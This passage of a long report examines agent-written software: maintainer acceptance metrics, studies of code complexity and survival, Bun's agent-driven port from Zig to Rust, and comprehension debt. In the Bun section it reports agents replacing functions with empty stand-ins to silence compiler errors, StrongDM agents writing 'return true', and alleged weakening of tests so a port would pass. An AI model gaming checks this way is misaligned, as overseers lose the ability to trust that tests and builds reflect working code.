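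The system used those acceptance rates to decide what to work on. He accepted 62% of accessibility changes, so the agents did more of them. He had merged 11 pull requests for operators (programs that automate server management) and closed 129, so the agents stopped attempting that work. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026), his paper on the project, adds that the system limited itself to two agent sessions at a time and advised its agents to keep changes under 50 lines, since he accepted those most often.

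Measuring acceptance before granting autonomy is sensible, and most maintainers could do it with a spreadsheet. But the rule for operator changes may stay in place after it stops being useful, because if agents never attempt another one, maintainers won't find out that a newer model does them well. Allowing one such pull request a week would fix this with little extra work. Measuring acceptance also favours work the maintainer finds easy to accept, which may not be the work users need.

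One drag-and-drop test nearly undermined the system because it failed about 15% of the time even when nothing was wrong. The maintainer spent three days fixing it. Ten independent tests with that failure rate would block about 80% of sound changes. OpenAI's team often reruns such tests, which is quicker than fixing them but can hide real faults. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, a change containing it has an 87.5% chance of passing within three tries.

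After four months, the project's tests ran 91% of its code. Over 82 days, the maintainer accepted about 81% of pull requests, and he says a bug report typically led to a merged fix in about half an hour. These figures are his own, and he doesn't report how many faults reached users. He acknowledges that the approach is untested on projects with more than one maintainer.

In April a user reported that the dashboard labeled a group of servers healthy while programs on them were failing to start. Before the maintainer saw the report, an agent had replied that this was intended because the label describes the servers, not the programs. The documents and tests supported that answer. But an agent that treats the documents as correct will also defend a confusing design, and the user's mistake may have been a good reason to change the label.

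### Complexity, warnings and duplication after adoption

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, tracked 806 GitHub projects before and after they adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor and followed both groups until August 2025. Comparing how much each group changed over the same months removes trends that affected every project.

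Adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score that increases with features such as nested conditions, rose by 42%. Both increases lasted. Duplication rose by 7%, which was not statistically significant.

He and colleagues attribute much of the increase in warnings to faster growth, since more code produces more warnings. Growth doesn't fully explain the increase in complexity, because a second model that accounted for the size of the codebase and the pace of earlier work still found complexity 9% higher with Cursor. They also estimate that complexity would have to triple to cancel out Cursor's speed gain, so the added complexity was probably not the only reason the gain disappeared. Many developers may also have used Cursor less once the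 novelty wore off.

Two later studies used similar measures. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) separated projects whose first AI tool was an agent from those that had already used AI code editors. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) looked only at projects whose first AI tool was an agent, and compared the least developed use of AI configuration files with more developed use.

| Projects | Change in complexity | Other changes |
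|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: Cursor adopters | +42% | Warnings +30%; duplication not significant |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*: agent was the first AI tool | +35% | Lines added +77%; duplication not significant |
| *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*: had used AI editors before | +43% | No significant change in lines added or duplication |
| *A Few Pages of Markdown*: least developed configuration | +53% | Warnings +24% |
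| *A Few Pages of Markdown*: more developed configuration | +27% | Warnings +14% |

The third row is the most worrying, because those projects became more complex without any measurable gain in speed. The last two rows suggest that instruction files may help keep code simple even if they don't help agents pass tests. But teams that write such files may also be more careful in other ways, and warnings were already rising in the less prepared group before it adopted agents.

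The evidence is weakest for duplication, a problem practitioners often complain about. The checker that He et al. used usually counts only blocks of at least 10 identical statements or 100 identical tokens, so it would miss six time-conversion functions that do the same job in different ways.

Results also depend on whether researchers count problems in total or per line. If a project goes from 100 problems in 10,000 lines to 150 in 20,000, the rate per thousand lines falls from 10 to 7.5, even though the project has 50 more problems. Farrag cites a study of Java projects in which per-line measures of design quality were misleading for this reason.

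### Later fixes and reverts

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked every line added to 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 until a later change altered or removed it. Lines from agents and people lasted about equally long, but bug fixes affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The estimate for reverts was 42% higher for agents, but the uncertainty ranged from 43% lower to more than three times as high, so it provides almost no evidence of a difference.

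Their other results support caution about unread code. When agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month corrected a fault were 8% higher. In projects that merged more pull requests without review, agents' code was also changed more often afterward, relative to people's code. A hurried team might both skip review and give its agents vague instructions, so the lack of review may not be what caused the extra changes.

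*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such results depend on the method. It applied several studies' methods to the same 854,139 lines and found that Xia and Miller's result on corrections changed depending on how bug-fix commits were identified. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with people about as well as two people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller's result is plausible but not settled. They used rules first and a model for unclear cases, and one of them checked 100 labels by hand and found close agreement.

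Rahman and colleagues also found that code from human-supervised agents, mostly Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than code written by people. This could be a sign of quality, but it could also mean that nobody uses the code or dares to change it.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agentic pull requests with the same number from people, all from before late November 2025. The agentic ones were about as likely to have introduced a bug, or less likely, and most differences were not significant. Complexity rose in every adoption study in the table, but the evidence on later faults is mixed and mostly concerns agents from 2024 and 2025.

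### When only agents can follow the code

OpenAI's team accepts code in a style that people may dislike, as long as it is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". Two experiments have tested whether agents can build on agents' code.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared how well agents build on their own code and on human code. The researchers removed working functions from real projects and had agents running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 write them again. They kept only the versions that passed the original tests, then gave each agent a later task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human one. Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors explained the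 gap better than common measures such as complexity, which generally didn't explain it.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents using newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on sequences of three real tasks from 50 Python projects. The agents' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes instead of the developers'. But this gap disappeared when the earlier changes had passed all their tests.

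Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even though their agents' code had passed its tests. The difference may be due to the newer models or to the size of the projects. Half of the projects Pan and colleagues used had under 1,750 lines of Python, which an agent can read in full. In both experiments, agents had written only a small part of each project, so neither shows how well agents would maintain a million lines of agent-written code.

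Pan and colleagues also found that agents rarely repaired earlier mistakes. In 68% of the later tasks, the agent started from code that already failed a test from an earlier task. Only 1.9% of those attempts ended with every test passing, and the agents were also less likely to complete the new task. The agents couldn't see the tests and weren't asked to repair the old faults, so the 1.9% doesn't measure how well they fix reported bugs. But the results suggest that unnoticed faults usually stay in the code and make later work harder.

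When Codex fails at a task, OpenAI's engineers look for a missing tool, document or check, and have Codex add it. If nobody can tell what is missing, a person has to read the code. At 500 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. If the layers confine the fault to a part with 20,000 lines, reading it would take a week. The team built the layers for agents, but they may be most valuable when the agents fail. That is a good reason to keep the code legible to people too, even if they seldom read it.

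### Changing the model or the supplier

A team that can't maintain its code by hand depends on whoever supplies its agents. The supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model, or release a new version that behaves differently. OpenAI's experiment provides little evidence about this risk, because the team works for its own supplier, but it does show how much money can be involved. Lopopolo told Latent Space that it was almost "negligent" to use fewer than a billion tokens a day, which costs roughly $2,000 to $3,000. At that level of use, a doubling of prices would add $730,000 to $1.1 million a year.

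KubeStellar's maintainer says replacing the model is "a weekend of work", whereas rebuilding the tests, instructions and measurements around it would take three months. His project had instruction files for both Claude and GitHub Copilot, so he had some experience with both. But he doesn't describe an actual switch or compare results before and after one, and nobody seems to have published measurements of one.

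His distinction is still useful. Tests, design documents and layer checks don't depend on the supplier, so a team that records its rules in these forms can keep them when it switches. Instructions that correct one model's habits may be useless or harmful with another, and tools written for one agent may need rewriting. Costs can also change. In the experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the same well-known Python tasks cost an average of $0.32 each with GPT-5.2 in Codex and $1.30 with Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

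Patel and Pan and their colleagues always had a model continue its own work, so their results don't show how well one supplier's agent can take over another's code. A team could test this by giving a rival agent 50 recently completed tasks, each starting from the code as it stood at the time, and comparing its success rate with that of the usual agent. If both succeed about three quarters of the time, the trial can reliably detect only a gap of about 17 percentage points or more. That is enough to tell whether a rival could keep the project running, but not which agent is slightly better.

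## Replacing a whole codebase: Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Clean-up agents repair a codebase a few lines at a time. In May 2026, the creator of Bun decided that such repairs would never fix the program's most persistent bugs, so he had agents translate all of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Eleven days later, he merged over a million new lines, far more than one person could have read in that time.

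Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles a project's files for release. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, now works for Anthropic. For much of the port, a translation meant to behave exactly like the original, he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic therefore stood to gain from a success as both Bun's owner and the model's supplier. Sumner (2026) discloses this in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, and most of the figures about the port are his.

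### Why Sumner wanted Rust

A program requests memory from the computer and has to release it when it's done. If it doesn't, its memory use keeps growing, which is called a leak. If it releases the same memory twice, or keeps using it after releasing it, it may crash or become open to attack. Zig leaves most of this to the programmer, while JavaScript has a garbage collector that frees unused memory automatically. Bun has to combine the two, so one side can free memory the other is still using. For example, the last Zig version fixed a crash that occurred when a program reset a compression stream while a background write was still using it.

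In Zig, developers must request the cleanup everywhere it is needed, while in Rust they write it once for each type of data and the compiler inserts it wherever a value goes out of scope. The Rust compiler also rejects code that uses a value after it has been released. Developers can bypass some of these checks in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need to call C libraries.

Sumner had planned to stay with Zig and add home-made safeguards modelled on Rust's. He disliked the plan because the safeguards would be more awkward to use than Rust and guarantee nothing. He thinks porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, working on nothing else, so he would never have attempted it. Agents made a port conceivable, and Bun's test suite could be used to check it. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they can run against either the Zig or the Rust version.

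### From a porting guide to 1,448 files

Sumner decided to translate everything at once and keep the old architecture, even if the result looked like Zig written in Rust syntax. A gradual move would have needed temporary code to connect the Zig and Rust parts. He planned to make the code more idiomatic Rust after the release.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a porting guide. Agents then made a table of lifetimes, the periods during which each piece of memory stays valid. Rust often requires this information in the code, but Zig programmers may leave much of it unwritten. The agents traced every field of every data structure through the program and proposed lifetimes for the difficult fields. Two reviewing agents checked each proposal for mistakes. Another round of review removed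 contradictions between the guide and the table.

The first trial covered 3 of the 1,448 Zig files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two adversarial reviewers looked for faults, and a fourth agent applied the corrections. Sumner says a reviewer receives only the diff, but that can't be quite right for this stage, since the reviewers also had to compare the new file with the Zig original and check it against the guide and the table. They did not see the first agent's reasoning.

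When Sumner started the same process on all the files, it went wrong in about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository and used git, the program that records its history. One agent set all uncommitted changes aside, another brought them back, and a third ran a command that discards them. Each command made sense for someone working alone. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned anything slow and all git commands except committing a specific file. He then divided the work among four copies with 16 agents in each. At their fastest, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

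### Compiler errors, then tests

Sumner also wanted to split the program into about 100 packages so that it would compile faster. Many parts of the Zig code depended on each other in circles, and untangling them exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The compiler ran once for each package and saved the errors to a file, which served as a task list. One agent fixed a batch of errors, two reviewed the fixes, and another applied the corrections.

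Some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. Others wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. The agents in StrongDM's factory took the same kind of shortcut when they wrote `return true`, though Bun's agents were trying to satisfy a compiler. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours. When something went wrong, he generally corrected the instructions, because correcting the code by hand would have fixed one file without removing the cause.

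Once the code compiled, it crashed on startup. Agents worked through the crashes one command at a time, then through the test suite in batches of about 100 files. Some tests write gigabytes to disk or start around 10,000 processes, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner limited the resources each test could use. In the first CI run, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

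By then Sumner had run about 50 workflows, scripts that give agents tasks from a queue until it is empty. The agents had made 6,502 commits, not counting merges. They replaced 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, with a diff that added 1,009,272 lines. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 16 cents per added line.

The models produced 690 million tokens of output, nearly 700 for every line in the final diff. A line of code usually takes only ten or twenty tokens, so the finished code was a small part of the output. The rest was presumably reasoning, reviews and discarded drafts.

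### A bug the reviewers caught

When Bun runs another program, it reads that program's output through a pipe and then closes the pipe. On Windows, it does this by calling libuv, a library written in C. libuv keeps the pipe's address and returns control to Bun before closing the pipe. A moment later, it closes the pipe and then calls a function in Bun that frees the memory.

The translated code handed the pipe to libuv correctly. But a Rust variable still owned the memory, so Rust would have freed it automatically a few lines later, before libuv had finished. libuv would then have used the freed memory, and Bun's function would have freed it a second time. An adversarial reviewer noticed this from the diff. The fix makes Rust give up ownership, so only Bun's function frees the memory.

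Rust's automatic cleanup, one of the main reasons for the port, caused the bug. The code compiled because the compiler can't detect that a C library has kept an address. About a fifth of Bun's code is C++, and Bun also embeds several C and C++ libraries, so the same mistake could occur at many other boundaries between Rust and C or C++.

Sumner says the reviewers caught many bugs and shows three of them. He doesn't report how many bugs they missed or how often they raised false alarms.

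### What Sumner read himself

| Material | Sumner's part | The agents' part |
|---|---|---|
| Porting guide and lifetime table | Discussed the translation rules and read both documents | Wrote and reviewed both |
| Reviews | Checked that reviewers caught real differences and enforced the guides | Wrote them |
| Rust code | Read "a lot" of it beside the Zig | Wrote all of it, with two reviewers for every line |
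| Tests | Confirmed that they really ran, and tried commands himself | Fixed the failures |

He doesn't say how much "a lot" is. If he read 500 lines an hour, 12 hours a day, for 11 days, he would have covered 66,000 lines, or under 7% of the diff. He was also supervising the workflows, and he had to read the Zig beside the Rust. Unless he read far faster, he merged more than 90% of the new code without reading it.

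When Sumner merged the Rust version on 14 May, he was confident enough to commit the project to Rust but not yet to release it to all of Bun's users. The delay gave other people time to find problems that he and the agents had missed.

### Three months to a stable release

The decision surprised many of Bun's users. On 5 May, Sumner had suggested on Hacker News that the new code might never become part of Bun, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* (2026), which draws on a report by heise. This fits his later account that he didn't expect the experiment to work until a few days in. He was also hiring people with more than five years' experience in C or C++ and Rust, according to OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*, so Bun still needed engineers who could understand the code.

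Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". In July Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust source files inside it, which confirms that the translated code was running on customers' machines. The deployment is also encouraging evidence about reliability, though Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features and Anthropic controls what it publishes about failures.

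Prisma, a database company, ran the Rust version in a hosting service and found it behaved better there than the stable release. Bun had leaked memory in that service, and its database connections had failed to recover after a pause. Prisma still says the unsafe code needs auditing and the translated code needs review, in pieces small enough for a person to follow.

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked a condition and also added a file to the list that Bun watches for changes. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of release builds. As a result, live updating stopped working in some projects even though it worked in the developers' test builds.

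Another regression is harder to excuse because a comment marked the faulty code as unfinished. The code that stores long filenames needed blocks with room for 2,048 entries. An agent wrote 64 instead and called the number a stand-in until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. The limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached it. The mistake got past two reviewers for every line and more than a million checks. A search for words such as "stand-in" before the merge might have found it.

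Version 1.4 took much longer than the port. Sumner promised it for 7 July, then for mid-August, and on 17 August for "tomorrow" (announcements collected in Piirainen, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*). Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Some of that time went to work other than repairing the port. The release notes, which cover everything since version 1.3, list many new features and over 2,900 fixed issues (Bun, 2026).

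During the wait, Bun's bot opened pull requests faster than the project could deal with them. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 1,277 open ones from the bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Reviewing each of those 2,475 for 15 minutes would take one person 619 hours, or about 15 working weeks. Just before the release, Piirainen reported more than 5,000 open pull requests, but his figure includes everybody's, so it doesn't show that the bot's count doubled again. Some were probably duplicates or out of date, but the project's decisions had plainly not kept pace with the bot, whose way of working Sumner had described as "Claude prompting Claude".

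Lockwood also points out that the well-known $165,000 price covers only the first 11 days and leaves out CI, employees' time and everything after the merge. He guesses that continued work at $10,000 a day would have brought the total close to $800,000 by late July, but the daily figure is invented.

Releases have continued since. Version 1.4.1 fixed 202 issues but introduced at least two faults, both of which Bun fixed in version 1.4.2. One leaked memory, and the other made `bun build` confuse the names of two variables, which stopped programs using the Elysia framework from loading and could make other programs calculate wrong results without reporting an error. Both faults came from changes made after the port. By 30 October, the hosting company Trigger.dev had moved to version 1.4.4, which uses the Rust code, according to *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026).

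### How much of the danger remains

In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the word "unsafe" in roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. The unsafe blocks contained about 27,000 lines, or 3.5% of the code, and 78% of the blocks were a single line long. He expects the number of uses to fall as the team rewrites the direct translation in more natural Rust, though it will stay higher than in a pure Rust program because Bun will keep its C and C++ libraries.

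Piirainen thinks the number of unsafe blocks suggests the port failed to deliver the memory safety that justified it. The port didn't make Bun completely safe, since a mistake in one unsafe line can corrupt memory that the other 96.5% of the code then uses. But the Zig version didn't mark unsafe code, so a developer hunting a memory error couldn't use those markings to narrow the search.

When Sumner had Bun bundle the same small project 2,000 times, the last Zig version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory, while the Rust version levelled off at about 609 MB. By July he had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occurred in the Rust version. The team also improved its leak detection during this period, so not all of the improvement came from switching to Rust.

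Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, makes a similar point about speed and size in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He says that Zig already supported the optimisation Sumner credits for a 2% to 5% gain in speed, and that the work that made Bun smaller had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner's figures on size partly support him. On Linux, the translation itself saved 6.8 MB of the 18 MB reduction that Sumner reported in July, and the rest came from separate work. On macOS, the initial saving was 5.5 MB, but the released version was about 1 MB larger than the last Zig version.

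Kelley would have spent more engineering time finding and fixing bugs in the Zig code. Piirainen asks why Bun didn't use the same agents for this. Nobody can say how well it would have worked, because no team ran the comparison. Neither Sumner nor Kelley is neutral, since Sumner's employer sells the model, and Kelley's project bans AI contributions and used to receive $60,000 a year from Bun.

### Three disputes about the evidence

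Kelley's best question is why the tests hadn't caught the bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, if those tests were good enough to justify merging a million lines that people hadn't reviewed.

By Sumner's account, he expected Rust's compiler, not the tests, to rule out many of the old memory errors. He used the tests to check that the new version still did what the old one did. Tests can be good at checking this while still missing memory errors. If the Zig version leaked memory in a situation that no test covered, the Rust version would pass with or without the leak. Sumner also had agents review every line.

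This explains why the port was not absurd, but the tests were not sufficient. They could detect a change in behaviour only if somebody had written a test for it, and at least 19 changes went undetected. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million checks in one run. Few projects have a comparable suite, so Kelley's question would be harder to answer for most of them.

Critics also claimed that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine. Sumner's reported figure of "0 tests skipped or deleted" doesn't contradict them, because an agent can weaken a test without doing either. Some changes may have been legitimate. One test expected Bun to reject a file with 25,000 nested tables, because reading it used to exhaust the available memory. The Rust version needed less memory and could read the file, so the test failed even though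 the program had improved. A list of every changed test with a reason for each would settle most of the dispute, as would running the test files from before the port against the new version and explaining each failure.

The third dispute is over whether the Bun team was fuzzing its code before the port. Sumner writes that the team was already fuzzing Bun around the clock. Kelley says the whole Bun team had told Zig's developers in calls that they weren't fuzzing anything, and he calls Sumner's claim untrue. The two may be describing different periods, and dated fuzzing records could settle the question. Changing the language was a reasonable next step if the bugs had survived constant fuzzing, but if nobody had tried fuzzing, the team had skipped a remedy that would have taken much less work.

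Sumner reports that all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files, have been fuzzed continuously since the merge. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to around 15 pull requests. An agent writes each fix, and people review it.

### What a port shows about new software

The port is strong evidence that agents can translate a large program when they have a working original and a demanding test suite. It is much weaker evidence about building a new program, which starts without either. Bun's agents could read the Zig to see what each function should do, and Bun's developers had spent about five years turning users' needs and past bugs into tests.

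The regression involving odd numbers of bytes shows how much this helped. Bun sometimes reads text in two-byte units, and the Zig version ignored a leftover byte at the end. The Rust version crashed. The team made it ignore the byte too, because Bun always had. In a new program, somebody would first have to decide whether to ignore the byte, report an error or do something else, and an agent's guess would look no different from a considered choice.

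The software developer Paul Dix thinks people overstate the importance of having an existing program as a reference. In a passage that Willison quotes, Dix argues that anyone who can build a verification system and give agents proper direction can get complex new software from them. This may well be true, but those conditions are hard to meet. If each of Bun's 60,624 tests had taken only five minutes to devise and write, the suite would represent about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. Agents could write such tests faster, but someone would still have to decide what the right results were. For a port, the old program's behavior already provides them.

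In October Bun added a TypeScript type checker, a port of Microsoft's that passes all 51,210 official tests. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, says that such tests "aren't enough" for something this complex. His team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and ran both checkers on them. They could then compare the error messages, down to the line and column, a check that is possible only because Microsoft's checker exists.

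New software often has parts that can be checked against a reference like this. A calendar program might read a standard file format that other programs already handle, and its agents could compare its results with theirs on thousands of files. The agents have no such comparison for the rule that decides which of two clashing appointments to move. A person's time is most useful there, first in deciding what the program should do and then in reading the code that does it.

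## Keeping people able to understand the software

Jarred Sumner could direct Bun's port because he had created the program and knew how its parts worked together. He kept the old architecture, so most of this knowledge stayed useful after agents rewrote the code. A team whose agents also design the program may never acquire such knowledge, and a team that hands an older program to agents can gradually lose it. Either team may go months without noticing, because the program keeps working.

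### What a maintainer knows beyond the code

Understanding a program means knowing what it does, why its developers built it that way, and what a change would break. A maintainer of the calendar program might know that it stores appointments in UTC but birthdays as plain dates. He might also know that this is because a call with someone abroad happens at one moment everywhere, while a birthday stays on the same date when the user flies to Tokyo. If somebody proposes storing everything in UTC for consistency, he can predict that some birthdays will appear on the wrong day.

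In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur called this knowledge the programmers' theory of the program. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world it serves, justify each part, and respond sensibly when users want something new. Naur argued that building this theory is the main purpose of programming, and that code and documents are secondary products.

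His best example is a compiler that one group wrote and a second group wanted to extend. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the first group's personal advice. Even so, it repeatedly proposed patches that ignored facilities the documents described at length and that would have ruined the design's simplicity. Members of the first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the new programmers' additions had made it useless. Coding agents make a similar mistake when they write a new helper function even though a suitable one already exists.

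Naur thought documents could never fully replace the theory. To fit a new feature into a program, a developer has to see how the feature resembles something the program already does, and Naur believed no set of rules could define that resemblance. He called a program dead once the team that held its theory had broken up, even if people still ran it. He wrote that a new team could not recover the theory from documents alone and would usually do better to solve the problem afresh.

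The argument rests on two cases that Naur saw or heard about, and its strongest claim is hard to test, because when developers take over an abandoned program and keep it working, Naur could reply that they have built a new theory of their own. The compiler example still supports a weaker claim, that a motivated group with good documents can make serious design mistakes. This should worry a team that relies on agents, since an agent typically starts a task with little more than the code, the documents and a request. Agents have also made it much easier to follow Naur's advice and start again, but if agents do the rewriting, the team still has no theory of the new program.

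### Harder work with less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. An operator then takes over only when something unusual has gone wrong. That requires more skill than ordinary work, but the operator has had less practice because the machine does the ordinary work.

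Bainbridge argued that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they gain such knowledge by acting and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on monitoring by operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have the same skills. Similarly, a developer who maintained the calendar program by hand for ten years may direct agents very well, but his success doesn't show that someone who starts with agents today will be able to do the same in ten years.

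Her argument about knowledge applies more directly to software maintenance than her points about physical control and decisions made within seconds. She notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A developer repairing a large program he has never read needs far longer to understand it.

### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

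Comprehension debt is the gap between the code a team runs and the code its members understand. Sanglé-Ferrière (2025), in *The real problem with AI coding*, credits the term to the software consultant Jason Gorman. The term extends the metaphor of technical debt, in which developers save time by releasing immature code but have to do extra work later. Osmani (2026) warns that comprehension debt is harder to notice than technical debt because the code looks clean and the tests pass.

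*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) traces the term "cognitive debt" to a 2025 study by Kosmyna and others of people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, where it referred to reduced mental engagement. In February 2026 Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, wrote about cognitive debt in software teams and noted that the term was already spreading. She argued that cognitive debt is in developers' minds, unlike technical debt, which is in the code, so even if agents write clear code, the people responsible for it may have "lost the plot".

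Many writers now use the two terms interchangeably. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) give the most practical definition, which compares what a team understands with what its present and future work requires it to understand. By this measure, a reliable module that nobody needs to change adds little debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that one obscure but critical component can add a lot. A team that uses AI heavily but checks and explains the results may have little debt, so the share of code that agents write is a poor measure of it.

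### How a team notices the debt

Storey describes a student team building a product over a semester. By week seven or eight, the team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is a single team, and she doesn't say how much of its code AI had written. She lists other warning signs, such as developers who hesitate to change anything and knowledge that only one or two people have.

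Planning suffers too. Suppose users of the calendar program ask for a second time zone in the weekly view. If the team has to ask an agent whether this will take a day or a month, it can't check the agent's estimate.

The debt is most obvious when something fails. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), some developers who could not understand the generated code gave its bugs back to the agents and relied on regression tests to check the repairs. This is reasonable as long as the agent succeeds, but if it can't fix a bug, somebody has to start learning the program during the failure.

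A team could look for the debt earlier by testing its predictions. Before an agent starts a change, a maintainer would write down which files the agent will need to edit and which features the change might affect, then compare the list with the diff and the test results. If the predictions get worse over several months, the team's understanding of the program is probably declining. The measure is untested, and a wrong prediction can also mean that the agent changed more than it needed to.

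### Experiments on learning and recall

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it, and half had an AI assistant that could write the code on request. In a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

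Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39%, while four who kept asking it to check or debug their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. But these groups are tiny, and people who ask good questions might have scored well anyway.

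SICPers' *Opinionated Read* objects that a quiz taken minutes after a task measures recall, and that skill might look different a week later. It also notes that the assistant used GPT-4o, a model from one of Anthropic's competitors. Still, Anthropic sells coding agents too, so it has little to gain from evidence that they can harm learning.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) partly answers the objection about timing. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the coding tasks, compared with 69% for those without it, but then recalled less (41% against 53%) and still scored lower after 48 hours. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the gap probably arose during the work. In another study of beginners, *ChatGPT in Introductory Programming* (2025), however, students with ChatGPT did about as well as those without it on questions about programming concepts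 after one assignment, and better after another.

### Experiments on people's own code

For a maintainer, it matters more whether people understand a program they have just produced with AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group had an agent that edited the files. The other had a chatbot that gave at most five lines of generic code at a time, so those students had to write most of the program themselves.

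The agent group built more accurate websites in less time, but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code, which they answered from memory apart from short excerpts. They did worse on three of the four kinds of question, but not on questions about how the site would behave if a given excerpt changed. This is the most encouraging result because those questions are the closest to maintenance, though a maintainer also has to find the relevant excerpt.

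Both groups then had to extend their websites without the agent. The agent group scored slightly higher, apparently because it started with better code. But after Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well each student's first version worked, the agent group did worse. Good code might similarly hide a team's weaker understanding until the code needs a change that the agent can't make.

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on much smaller programs. Each participant wrote one Java method by hand, produced another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The experimenters then planted faults in all three, using a prepared solution for the third, and asked the participants to find them.

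| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Produced with the chat model | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People who had used the model therefore still understood the code much better than a stranger would. The model saved them about ten minutes of programming on average and added only half a minute to the search for faults, so the time saved would make up for the extra time in about 20 such searches. But participants missed 20% of the faults in code they had produced with the model, compared with 11.5% in code they had written themselves, and one missed fault can take far more than ten minutes to deal with. About half of them rated their understanding of both programs equally, so people may not always notice the difference.

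These programs were all small, and the participants had worked on them minutes or hours earlier. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model might write clearer code, or might make so few mistakes that people pay even less attention to the result.

### Lost skill and lost knowledge

Debugging skill and knowledge of a particular program are separate kinds of understanding. An experienced developer who joins a new project has only the skill, while a beginner who has just written a small program by hand may know it thoroughly but be unable to debug anyone else's. Agents could reduce either kind, and the evidence differs for each.

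| | People still learning | Experienced maintainers |
|---|---|---|
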